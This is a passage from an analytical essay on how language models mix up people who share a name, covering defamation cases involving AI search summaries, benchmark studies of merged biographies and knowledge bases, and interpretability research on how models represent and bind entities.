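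The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac lost a concert because of a similar error. In December 2025, a First Nation north of Halifax cancelled his performance because of a summary by Google's AI Overviews, which appear at the top of search results. MacIsaac told the press that the summary falsely listed convictions for sexual assault and other offences. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports that he later learned the content came from online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same last name. Godin's *AI misinformation leads to ‘mistaken identity,’ concert cancellation* places that man in Newfoundland.

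If that account of the articles is right, Google's system attributed facts about one real man to another, so it was not purely guessing. It is less clear that the system merged the two men, because it may have searched for "Ashley MacIsaac", found an article about another MacIsaac, and misidentified him as the fiddler. To conclude that it merged them, one would also want to see the reverse error, such as a summary that credits the other man with the fiddler's music awards. The Canadian Press neither reproduces the summary nor names the articles. Google said, according to rdnewsnow, that it uses cases of misinterpreted online content to improve the system, which is consistent with either a merger or a misidentification.

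MacIsaac sued for $1.5 million in February 2026. He dropped the case on 29 July, before any court had tested his claims (Ridder, 2026, *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit*).

Language models can also mix up people because they appear in the same story. James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over AI Overviews about him. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) summarises the complaint he filed on 14 October 2026. Keene alleges that Google described him in May 2025 as serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and in June 2026 as serving life without parole in Butner, North Carolina. The television series *Black Bird* dramatises how Keene befriended a suspected serial killer in prison. The life sentence may well come from that man's biography, although the two have quite different names.

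These are allegations, and Bot Mutiny, a small outlet, found no response from Google in the record. If they are true, similar errors occurred more than a year apart, which is hard to explain by one unlucky wording. Keene also says that Google cited Wikipedia for the life sentence, though the article didn't mention one. If so, the error wasn't copied from that article, but it could have been copied from somewhere else.

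The case of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public profile, looks different. In March 2025 the privacy organisation noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority that ChatGPT had said he murdered two of his sons and tried to kill the third. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children. noyb said it had searched newspaper archives for someone ChatGPT might have confused him with, but had found no explanation there.

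Without a second person, there is no evidence of a merger, and the model's claim about the murders was most likely a guess. However, noyb may have missed a source in its search, and one answer isn't enough to show that the model had a settled false belief about Holmen. Robby Starbuck's defamation suit against Google, which Judge Adams is hearing in Delaware, also suggests invention. Starbuck alleges that Google's AI cited nonexistent news articles to support its false statements about him.

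We can't calculate a rate from cases like these. If a search engine describes a professor as a terrorist, the professor has a reason to sue. A convicted terrorist described as a professor probably doesn't. Lawsuits therefore tend to show errors in only one direction, although a merger should produce errors in both.

### Biographies of people who share a name

An experiment avoids this problem because the researchers choose the names. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) picked 500 names at random from Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, which list the articles that share a title. Each name belonged to 4.6 entities on average. For each name, a search program fetched five Wikipedia passages of about 100 words, which covered roughly 2.2 of those entities on average. A model then had to write a biography of "the person" from those passages alone.

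Llama-2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth date belongs to a swimmer and the death date to a man known for American football. The short lifespan might make a reader suspicious, but other mixtures contain no such clue. One biography of John Hemming described an explorer born in Vancouver in 1935, but included a second John Hemming's grammar school and a third's physics degree from Oxford.

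The usual way to score such a text, FActScore, splits it into single claims and counts the share that Wikipedia supports. The Hemming biography scores 100%, for the reason that makes checking statements one at a time unreliable. Chiang and Lee's replacement, D-FActScore, adds two steps:

1. It groups the claims that an uninformed reader would take to be about the same individual.
2. It finds the real person who best fits each group, and counts a claim as correct only if that person's Wikipedia page supports it.

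The score is the number of correct claims divided by the number of all claims. The Hemming biography now gets 71%.

D-FActScore alone still can't distinguish a merger from ordinary mistakes, because both Anna Berg models score seven out of twelve if the chemist counts as the best match. The gap between the old score and D-FActScore does distinguish them. The model with the merger drops from twelve to seven, and the other drops only from eight to seven.

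Three annotators scored 300 of the biographies by hand, 100 from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | Apparent biographies per text | Real people per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually distinguished the people in the passages and wrote a separate short biography for each. Llama's texts each appeared to describe one person but combined facts about 1.7 people on average. Llama scored higher than Tulu on the old score because it copied sentences faithfully, but lower on the new one because those sentences came from the wrong people's pages.

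Chiang and Lee then had GPT-3.5 score the texts for all 500 names and five models. The gaps were smaller, from 1.5 percentage points for ChatGPT to 8.6 for Llama-2 13B, partly because the automatic method misses some mixing. On the texts that people had also scored, its D-FActScore for Llama was eight points too high. The paper's abstract reports a drop of over 10% for four open models, but only Llama-2 13B reaches that in any of the published results. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama did hardly any better than the small one. It included more people in each text without making clear that they were different people.

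All five models date from 2023 or earlier, so the numbers can't be used to estimate the error rates of current systems. But in 2026 Zhu and colleagues found agents still making the same type of error, attaching facts about one item to another.

Few of the models' claims can be guesses, because Wikipedia supports more than nine in ten of them. The models also weren't repeating a merger from their sources, because the passages came from separate articles and had titles such as "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". But the facts were in the prompt, so a mixed biography shows only that the model combined two people's passages while writing. The model may have learned nothing about either Dick Hanley in training, or it may have learned about both and be able to answer correctly when asked only about the swimmer.

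The set-up also encouraged the models to mix people with the same name. Chiang and Lee asked for a biography of one person and warned the models that some passages might be irrelevant, but not that they might be about someone else with the same name. The sample answers they showed the models first also each described a single person. They tried samples with ambiguous names too, hoping the models would learn to choose one person, but found no consistent improvement.

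Another result suggests that what the models had learned in training mattered little here. When a text described only one person although the passages covered several, that person had the most-read Wikipedia page in just 45% to 55% of cases. If the models had relied on their training, they should have favoured the most famous person more often.

Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, address the same weakness by rewriting each claim before it is checked. "Ann Jansson won a medal at the European Athletics Championships" might match a page about the wrong Ann Jansson, so they add "the Swedish footballer". The addition has to be short, because if it also included her birthday and club, a true claim could fail just because the source didn't mention her birthday. In a test on ChatGPT's answers, Gunjal and Durrett estimated that existing rewriting methods add too much in about 6% of claims.

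The claim "The chemist Anna Berg grew up in Tromsø" already includes a description that distinguishes her from others with the same name. The method's weak point is that it relies on GPT-4 to determine whether a name needs such a description, by asking it whether several people have that name. A model that had merged the two Anna Bergs could answer that there is only one, and the method would then leave out the word "chemist".

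### A database built from a model's answers

*Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (August 2026) describes GPTKB 2.0, a database built from a language model's stored knowledge. The researchers first asked GPT-5.1 for facts about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, without giving it any documents. Each fact had three parts, as in "Argentina, capital, Buenos Aires". They then asked for facts about every new person or thing that appeared in the answers. After 70 days and $6,992 in fees, the database held 38.4 million facts and 1.6 million entries.

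The difficult step is to decide whether a name in a new fact belongs to an existing entry. Suppose GPT-5.1 states that *Munich* is a notable work of the actor Mathieu Amalric, and the database already has an entry for Munich, the capital of Bavaria. The procedure runs as follows:

1. A program finds the five existing entries with the most similar names.
2. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, reads the new fact and the descriptions of those entries. It picks one, or answers that none fits or that it can't tell.
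3. If none fits, GPT-5.1 writes a one-sentence description, in this case of a film from 2005.
4. GPT-5-mini compares this description with those of entries that have exactly the same name. If there is still no match, the film gets its own entry.

The fourth step is for very common names. The database has 309 entries called "Faculty of Law", too many for a list of five candidates. Whenever the program later queries GPT-5.1 about the film, it includes the description with the name.

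Human judges checked 100 cases of each kind of decision:

| Decision | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same name, put in one entry | 98 | 2 |
| Same name, kept in separate entries | 100 | 0 |
| Different names, put in one entry | 91 | 9 |
| Different names, kept in separate entries | 95 | 5 |

For the last row, the judges compared each of 100 entries with the 20 entries whose names were closest, so they could have missed duplicates with very different names. They found, for example, that one square in Mexico City had two entries, "Plaza Etiopía" and "Etiopía / Plaza de la Transparencia".

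Two errors in 100 doesn't measure how often the system merges namesakes, because most decisions to put a name in an existing entry presumably involve no namesake. When a new fact places a star in Taurus and the database already contains the constellation, for example, the right entry is easy to choose. If only four of the 100 names had belonged to somebody with a namesake in the database, two errors would mean that the system failed in half of those cases. The sample is also small, and two errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%.

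One of the two errors involved women who share a name, like the two Anna Bergs. GPT-5.1 stated that Eleonora Gonzaga influenced Guidobaldo II della Rovere, a duke of Urbino. The judges took her to be his mother, who lived from 1493 to 1550. GPT-5-mini assigned the fact to a later Eleonora Gonzaga, who became Holy Roman Empress after marrying Ferdinand II in 1622. Because one model supplied the fact and another assigned it, the error doesn't show that either model had merged the women. GPT-5.1 may have drawn only on what it had learned about the duke's mother, while GPT-5-mini had to choose from a list in which the empress had the right name and came from the right family.

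The researchers also compared GPTKB 2.0 with a simpler method that gives each spelling one entry. In a small database about ancient Babylon, that method put Paris the city and Paris the Trojan prince in the same entry. The researchers call this a conflation, which is a fair description of the database. But the program merged the two because it used the name as an identifier, so the error doesn't show that the model mistakes the prince for the city.

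Even in the full version, the rates reflect the procedure as much as the models. When the researchers used the same models but left out the fourth step, 22 of 100 sampled entries had duplicates elsewhere in the database. The paper's opening claim that language models "natively possess no representation of entities" therefore needs evidence from inside the models, which a count of database entries can't provide.

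The 100 correct separations rule out the most extreme kind of merger for those pairs. Given some context, GPT-5.1 could describe the album *Brother Jack* as one thing and the character in Ralph Ellison's *Invisible Man* as another. A model that can do this might still list facts about the album under the character. The judges of these decisions checked only whether two entries stood for different things. Other judges found that 94.5% of a sample of 200 facts were true, but they didn't check whether the false ones were true of a namesake.

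The database would make that easy to investigate, because it contains 41,275 names that belong to more than one entry. An examiner could collect the false facts under each entry and count how many are true of a namesake and, for comparison, how many are true of an unrelated entry of the same type. This would come closer to measuring how often models merge namesakes than anything published so far, at least for namesakes that the procedure has already separated.

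### Models that claim to be another model

Language models also make mistakes about themselves. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) collected reports of models that gave the wrong name or developer. When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro claimed to be Baidu's Wenxin. GPT-4 called itself GPT-3. Spark, from the Chinese company iFlytek, appeared to accept that OpenAI had developed it and sent a user to OpenAI's website for technical details. The researchers then tested 27 models with questions such as "Who are you?" and found what they call identity confusion in seven of them (25.93%).

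Their category covers more than models that mistake themselves for other models. It also includes a model that wrongly claims it can make medical diagnoses, and one that describes itself too vaguely. The 26% therefore does not measure how often models merge distinct things, and developers have long since replaced the models it covers.

A model's claim to be ChatGPT could also be true if a company had secretly put its own name on OpenAI's model. Li and colleagues tested for this by comparing outputs, since versions of one model tend to give more similar distributions of answers than unrelated models do. The confused models' outputs differed clearly from one another, so the researchers concluded that the claims were hallucinations and that nobody had copied a model.

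That conclusion holds for wholesale copying, but a company could still have trained its model partly on another model's answers. This could teach the model to write "I am ChatGPT" without making the rest of its output much like the other model's. iFlytek gave a similar explanation, saying that Spark had learned from widely used datasets that happened to contain OpenAI's links. The term "hallucination" is too broad to identify the type of error, because it covers all the types distinguished here: mergers, false beliefs, slips and guesses.

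The individual reports suggest different answers. If Gemini-Pro names Google when the question is in English, its claim to be Wenxin is a slip. GPT-4's training texts presumably contained far more about GPT-3 than about GPT-4, which did not yet exist, so "GPT-3" may be just a good guess. Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, is the best candidate for a settled false belief. It answered in Chinese that Baidu had developed it, denied that Google had, and kept to this when the user switched to English. But this reportedly all happened in one exchange, and a new conversation in English would have been a better test.

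None of these reports shows a merger. A model that had merged itself with Wenxin should combine facts about both, crediting Wenxin with Google's products as readily as it credits itself with Baidu's. Bard's answers replaced one developer with the other, which looks more like a mistake about Bard alone. An examiner could check by asking in separate conversations who developed Wenxin, who developed Bard, and who developed the system that is answering. If only the third answer is wrong, the model has kept the two systems distinct and misidentified itself as one of them.

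## What do a model's internal representations show about whom it keeps apart?

A model that mixes up two people's lives in an answer may still store the two separately. If its weights are public, researchers can look for that separation directly in the numbers the network computes while producing an answer.

### Reading and intervening

As a model processes a text, it computes a long list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token at every layer. Unlike the weights, which are fixed after training, activations depend on the text, so "Berg" has different activations in an article about catalysts than in a report on a skating competition.

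Researchers can study activations by measuring which ones are close together, or by training a *probe*. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts something from the activations alone, such as whether "Berg" refers to the chemist or the skater. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information, but the model may never use it.

To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the activations while the model is running and check whether the answer changes. In *patching*, they copy activations from one text into the processing of another. In *steering*, they add or subtract a pattern of numbers associated with a concept. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a simple example in its research summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state that contains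 Dallas, a pattern for Texas became active and the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this pattern with the one for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was therefore using the Texas pattern to find the capital, which a probe could not have shown.

A model can also fail to use information that is visible in its input. *Same Entity, Different Script* (2026) tested whether a model could tell that two names belonged to the same person. When both names were in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the model correctly answered "same" for only 8.5% of the matching pairs. A simple classifier that compared the spellings separated matching from non-matching pairs with a balanced accuracy of 93.3%. The model also answered "different" for every non-matching pair, so its errors may come from a general tendency to give that answer rather than from splitting.

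Interventions can also mislead, because researchers who search long enough for activations that change an answer may find some that the model doesn't normally rely on. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) guards against this by comparing its interventions with random ones and by checking that an intervention fitted to one kind of text also works on others.

### Do mentions of different people form separate clusters?

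Sakata and colleagues, who found that Llama-2 7B separates the two Georgias, measured how well five models separate thousands of entities in about 160,000 sentences. The models were GPT-2, two sizes of Llama-2, Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each mention of an entity, they took the activations at the last token of its name. These models process text from left to right, so the activations at a name can't reflect anything that comes after it. To get around this, the researchers gave each model every sentence twice and took the activations from the second copy.

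Suppose we apply the measure to Joe Biden by averaging all the activations for him and drawing a group around that average. *Purity* is the share of mentions in the group that are of Biden, and it falls if the model mixes him with other people. *Inverse purity* is the share of all mentions of Biden that are in the group, and it falls if the model scatters them. An F1 score combines the two, and it is 1 only if the group contains every mention of Biden and no mentions of anyone else.

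The paper's overall range of 0.66 to 0.9 covers these F1 scores for both easier and harder names. The models scored about 0.8 to 0.9 on names that several entities share, such as "Oxford" for the city and the university, and 0.66 to 0.8 on entities that have several names. The two ranges aren't directly comparable because the researchers grouped the data differently for each. A high average can also hide a few pairs that a model mixes completely, so a score of 0.9 doesn't mean that the model keeps nine out of ten people apart.

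Scores were lowest for entities with very dissimilar names. Llama-2 7B scored only 0.5 on the basketball team Saski Baskonia, which has also played as Taugrés. Names like these also made the model's answers less consistent. Sakata and colleagues had the model complete sentences about when organisations were founded and where they had their headquarters, varying which of the organisation's names each sentence used. The most common answer made up 71% of answers when the names were similar, but only 39% when they were very different.

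The separation develops early in the network. For entities that share a name, Llama-2 7B scored 0.38 at the input and 0.87 eight layers later. Across the models, scores peaked about a fifth of the way through. For entities with several names, scores then fell, perhaps because the later layers mainly serve to predict the next word.

The information is also compact. Llama-2 7B has 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, but 20 dimensions were enough for an F1 score of 0.90, about 3% below the score with all 4,096. However, Sakata and colleagues chose these dimensions with a method that uses known labels to find the best separation between groups. The high score shows that the representations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

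If a model has merged the two Anna Bergs, their mentions should form a single cluster. If both women are mentioned equally often, about half of the mentions grouped around the chemist's average would refer to the skater, so purity would be about 0.5. But two clusters would not prove that the model keeps the women apart, because the activations at "Berg" also reflect the rest of the sentence. Texts about laboratories and texts about ice rinks could form two clusters even if the model treats them as being about one woman.

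To check for this, an examiner could use a person with two careers, such as Brian May, who is both the guitarist of Queen and an astrophysicist. If mentions of May in articles about music and astronomy are as far apart as mentions of the two Anna Bergs, the distance between the Bergs may reflect only the difference in topic.

The measure can also miss a merger entirely. Sakata and colleagues point out that it can't detect that a model confuses Barack Obama with Michelle Obama unless the data contains mentions of both.

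In their one intervention, they asked Llama-2 13B whether X referred to, for example, San Diego or San Francisco, and replaced the activations at X with those from a mention of one of the two cities. With activations from an early layer, the model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so it can use at least some of this information. But it did only slightly better on entities with cleaner clusters (correlation 0.18), so a clean cluster is a poor guide to whether the model will answer correctly.

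### Keeping people apart within one text

Those clusters mostly concern people and things the models learned about in training. A model also has to keep track of people who appear only in its prompt. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, using short texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. When asked where Bob lives, a model can get the capital of Thailand from its weights, but only the text links Bob to Thailand, so the model's activations must carry that link.

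"How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?" reports that LLaMA 30B uses a kind of tag, called a *binding ID*, to track which facts go with which person. When a prompt pairs Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, the model adds one tag to the activations for "Alice" and "France" and a different tag to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country that has the same tag.

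Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags on the two countries and nothing else. The model then gave Alice's city as Bangkok and Bob's as Paris, and its accuracy fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they swapped the tags on the names as well, the tags matched again and accuracy recovered to at least 97%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. All sufficiently large models in two families used such tags, although the researchers found a different mechanism on one question-answering task.

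They also use the word "confused" for a model whose answers don't fit any consistent text. This differs from the philosophers' sense, because a model that has merged two people may answer quite consistently, as the model with exchanged tags does.

*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), a later study of nine models, found that looking people up by their position in the text works well near the beginning and end but becomes unreliable in the middle, so models combine it with two other mechanisms.

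In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) asked whether a single token can carry information about two people. They gave Qwen3-32B lists of eight characters, each described in four sentences that implied one of 15 traits, such as patience. A probe could predict a character's trait almost perfectly from the model's activations at the full stops in that character's description, and could often predict the previous character's trait too. The model encoded the two traits differently, in what Bogdan and Lindsey call the *current-entity slot* and the *prior-entity slot*.

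They then intervened on each slot. Suppose a list describes Alice as tall and then Bob as cool. The tokens about Bob carry information about Alice in the prior-entity slot, and changing it affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" But changing the information about Alice's height in these tokens had almost no effect when the model was asked whether anyone was tall, or which character was tall. Only changes to the tokens about Alice herself affected those answers. A probe alone would have suggested that the model could look up Alice's height in either place.

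This limitation should cause errors when a model has to link one word to two people. Bogdan and Lindsey tested 100 variations on "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." A reader can easily tell that Bob prepares drinks, but Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing. Larger open-weight models also made regular mistakes. Two recent frontier models at the time, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, mostly succeeded.

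Older closed models such as GPT-4o struggled too, so the difference is not simply between open and closed models. A model could score even 75% without understanding the sentences, by linking each object to one person and guessing about the other. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest several ways the frontier models might manage the harder version, but they could test only those models' answers, not their activations. They also required an immediate answer, whereas a model that reasons in writing first can restate the facts in separate sentences.

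A model can therefore attach a fact to the wrong person within one text without having merged anyone in its weights. Suppose a user pastes in profiles of both Anna Bergs, and the model says that the skater's coach trained the chemist. If the model mixed up the profiles while processing them, the error should disappear in a new conversation without the profiles, whereas a merger in the weights would remain.

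The people in these experiments also had different names. Binding IDs don't depend on the name, so in principle the two Anna Bergs could have different IDs. But a question about "Anna Berg" would match both unless it included a description.

### Familiar names and guesses

A shared name can cause a different kind of error if it makes a model treat an unknown person as familiar. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of familiarity in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks the model's activations down into many *features*, only a few of which are active at once.

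An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature was active almost only for known entities, and another almost only for unknown ones. The first responded to "Michael Jordan" and the second to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The same two features separated known from unknown basketball players, films, cities and songs.

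Ferrando and colleagues then steered the chat version of the model with these features. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and led the model to invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

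The researchers also found that the unknown-entity feature interferes with recall. Components called attention heads normally fetch facts about the entity, and the feature makes them attend less to the last token of its name.

Anthropic describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features for known entities suppress this refusal. If the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person, these features may still suppress the refusal, and the model then makes a plausible guess. The researchers produced such mistakes deliberately by activating the features for a known answer in a question about Michael Batkin, whom the model did not recognise. It then answered quite consistently that he plays chess.

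This suggests how a namesake could cause an error without a merger. Suppose a model has learned a lot about the skater Anna Berg and nothing about the chemist Anna Berg. A user asks where the chemist grew up, and the name activates the known-entity feature because of the skater. The model then guesses instead of declining to answer. If it guesses Tromsø, and the skater has no connection to that city, her only effect on the answer was to make the name familiar.

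We can't tell from the known-entity feature whether this happened, because the feature would also be active if the model had merged the two women. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature wouldn't help either, since that makes a model withhold facts as well as guesses. An examiner would have to find out whether the answer "Tromsø" depends on stored information about the skater.

### Does a model have anything like a mental file?

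The structures that researchers have found in models each share some features with a mental file.

| Structure | Does it distinguish individuals? | Does it last beyond one text? | What did interventions show? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters of mentions (Sakata and colleagues) | Mostly | No, but the model can form them again from its weights | The model can use some of the information |
| Binding IDs (Feng and Steinhardt) | Yes, within the text | No | Exchanging them reverses the answers |
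| Current-entity and prior-entity slots (Bogdan and Lindsey) | Only by their place in the text | No | The model looks up facts about individuals only in the current-entity slot |
| Known-entity features (Ferrando and colleagues) | No | Yes | They affect whether the model answers |
| Neurons tied to single entities (Yona and colleagues) | Mostly, but some entities share one | Yes | Activating one can bring back facts, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B |

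Models seem to work out facts about the things in a text when they need them, rather than keeping a file on each thing and updating it as they go. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts in which things are put somewhere, moved or removed. The models gathered the relevant information all at once, at the last token, once the question was clear, instead of updating it after every sentence. Steele and colleagues likewise found that when a flower is red in reality but purple in a painting, models work out again from the text which colour belongs where, and do not store the answer. Binding IDs are closer to what Goodman and Gray call coordination than to files, because they mark pieces of information as belonging together without putting them in a container.

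The best candidates for files in the weights are the neurons that Yona and colleagues found and named "entity cells", after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person. But these neurons don't hold the facts about an entity, so they are more like a file's label than the file itself. On Clarke's undemanding definition of a file, an entity cell together with the weights it draws on might qualify. If a file has to be a separate store with its own contents, none of these experiments has found one.

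We can still ask whether a model has one route to its facts about Anna Berg where it should have two. Nobody seems to have published an experiment on this, but patching suggests one:

1. Record the activations at the name in "the skater Anna Berg" and copy them into the same place in "the chemist Anna Berg".
2. Ask for facts that neither profession gives away, such as a birth year or a sister's name.
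3. Do the same with the two Georgias, which the model should keep apart, and with Brian May the guitarist and Brian May the astrophysicist, whom it should treat as one man.

If the model keeps the women apart, its answers should change from the chemist's facts to the skater's, as they should for the Georgias. If it has merged them, its answers should stay the same, as they should for Brian May. These comparisons are necessary because the answers would also stay the same if the patching didn't work. The examiner could then suppress whatever gives access to the chemist's facts and see whether the skater's disappear too. This second test wouldn't be enough by itself, because distinct things can share a neuron, as Madrid and Atlético de Madrid do.

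Interventions might also distinguish one merged file from two linked ones. If the model keeps separate information about the two women but takes them to be the same person, it should get from the chemist to the skating title through the skater, like getting from Dallas to Austin through Texas. Blocking that intermediate step should remove the title from the model's answers about the chemist but leave her patents. A merged file would have no such step.

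All these predictions need to be tested on known mergers. Researchers could create some by training small models on invented biographies, as Zucchet and colleagues did, but giving some pairs of people the same name. If they also varied how often the texts included a distinguishing description, some models would probably keep a pair apart while others mixed them up in their answers. Comparing the two groups would show which internal differences accompany a merger.

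Finding only one representation of Anna Berg would be weaker evidence for merging than finding two would be for separation, because the model may represent the second woman somewhere nobody has looked. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short prompts, and that it takes a few hours to understand what the method finds on a prompt of a few dozen words.
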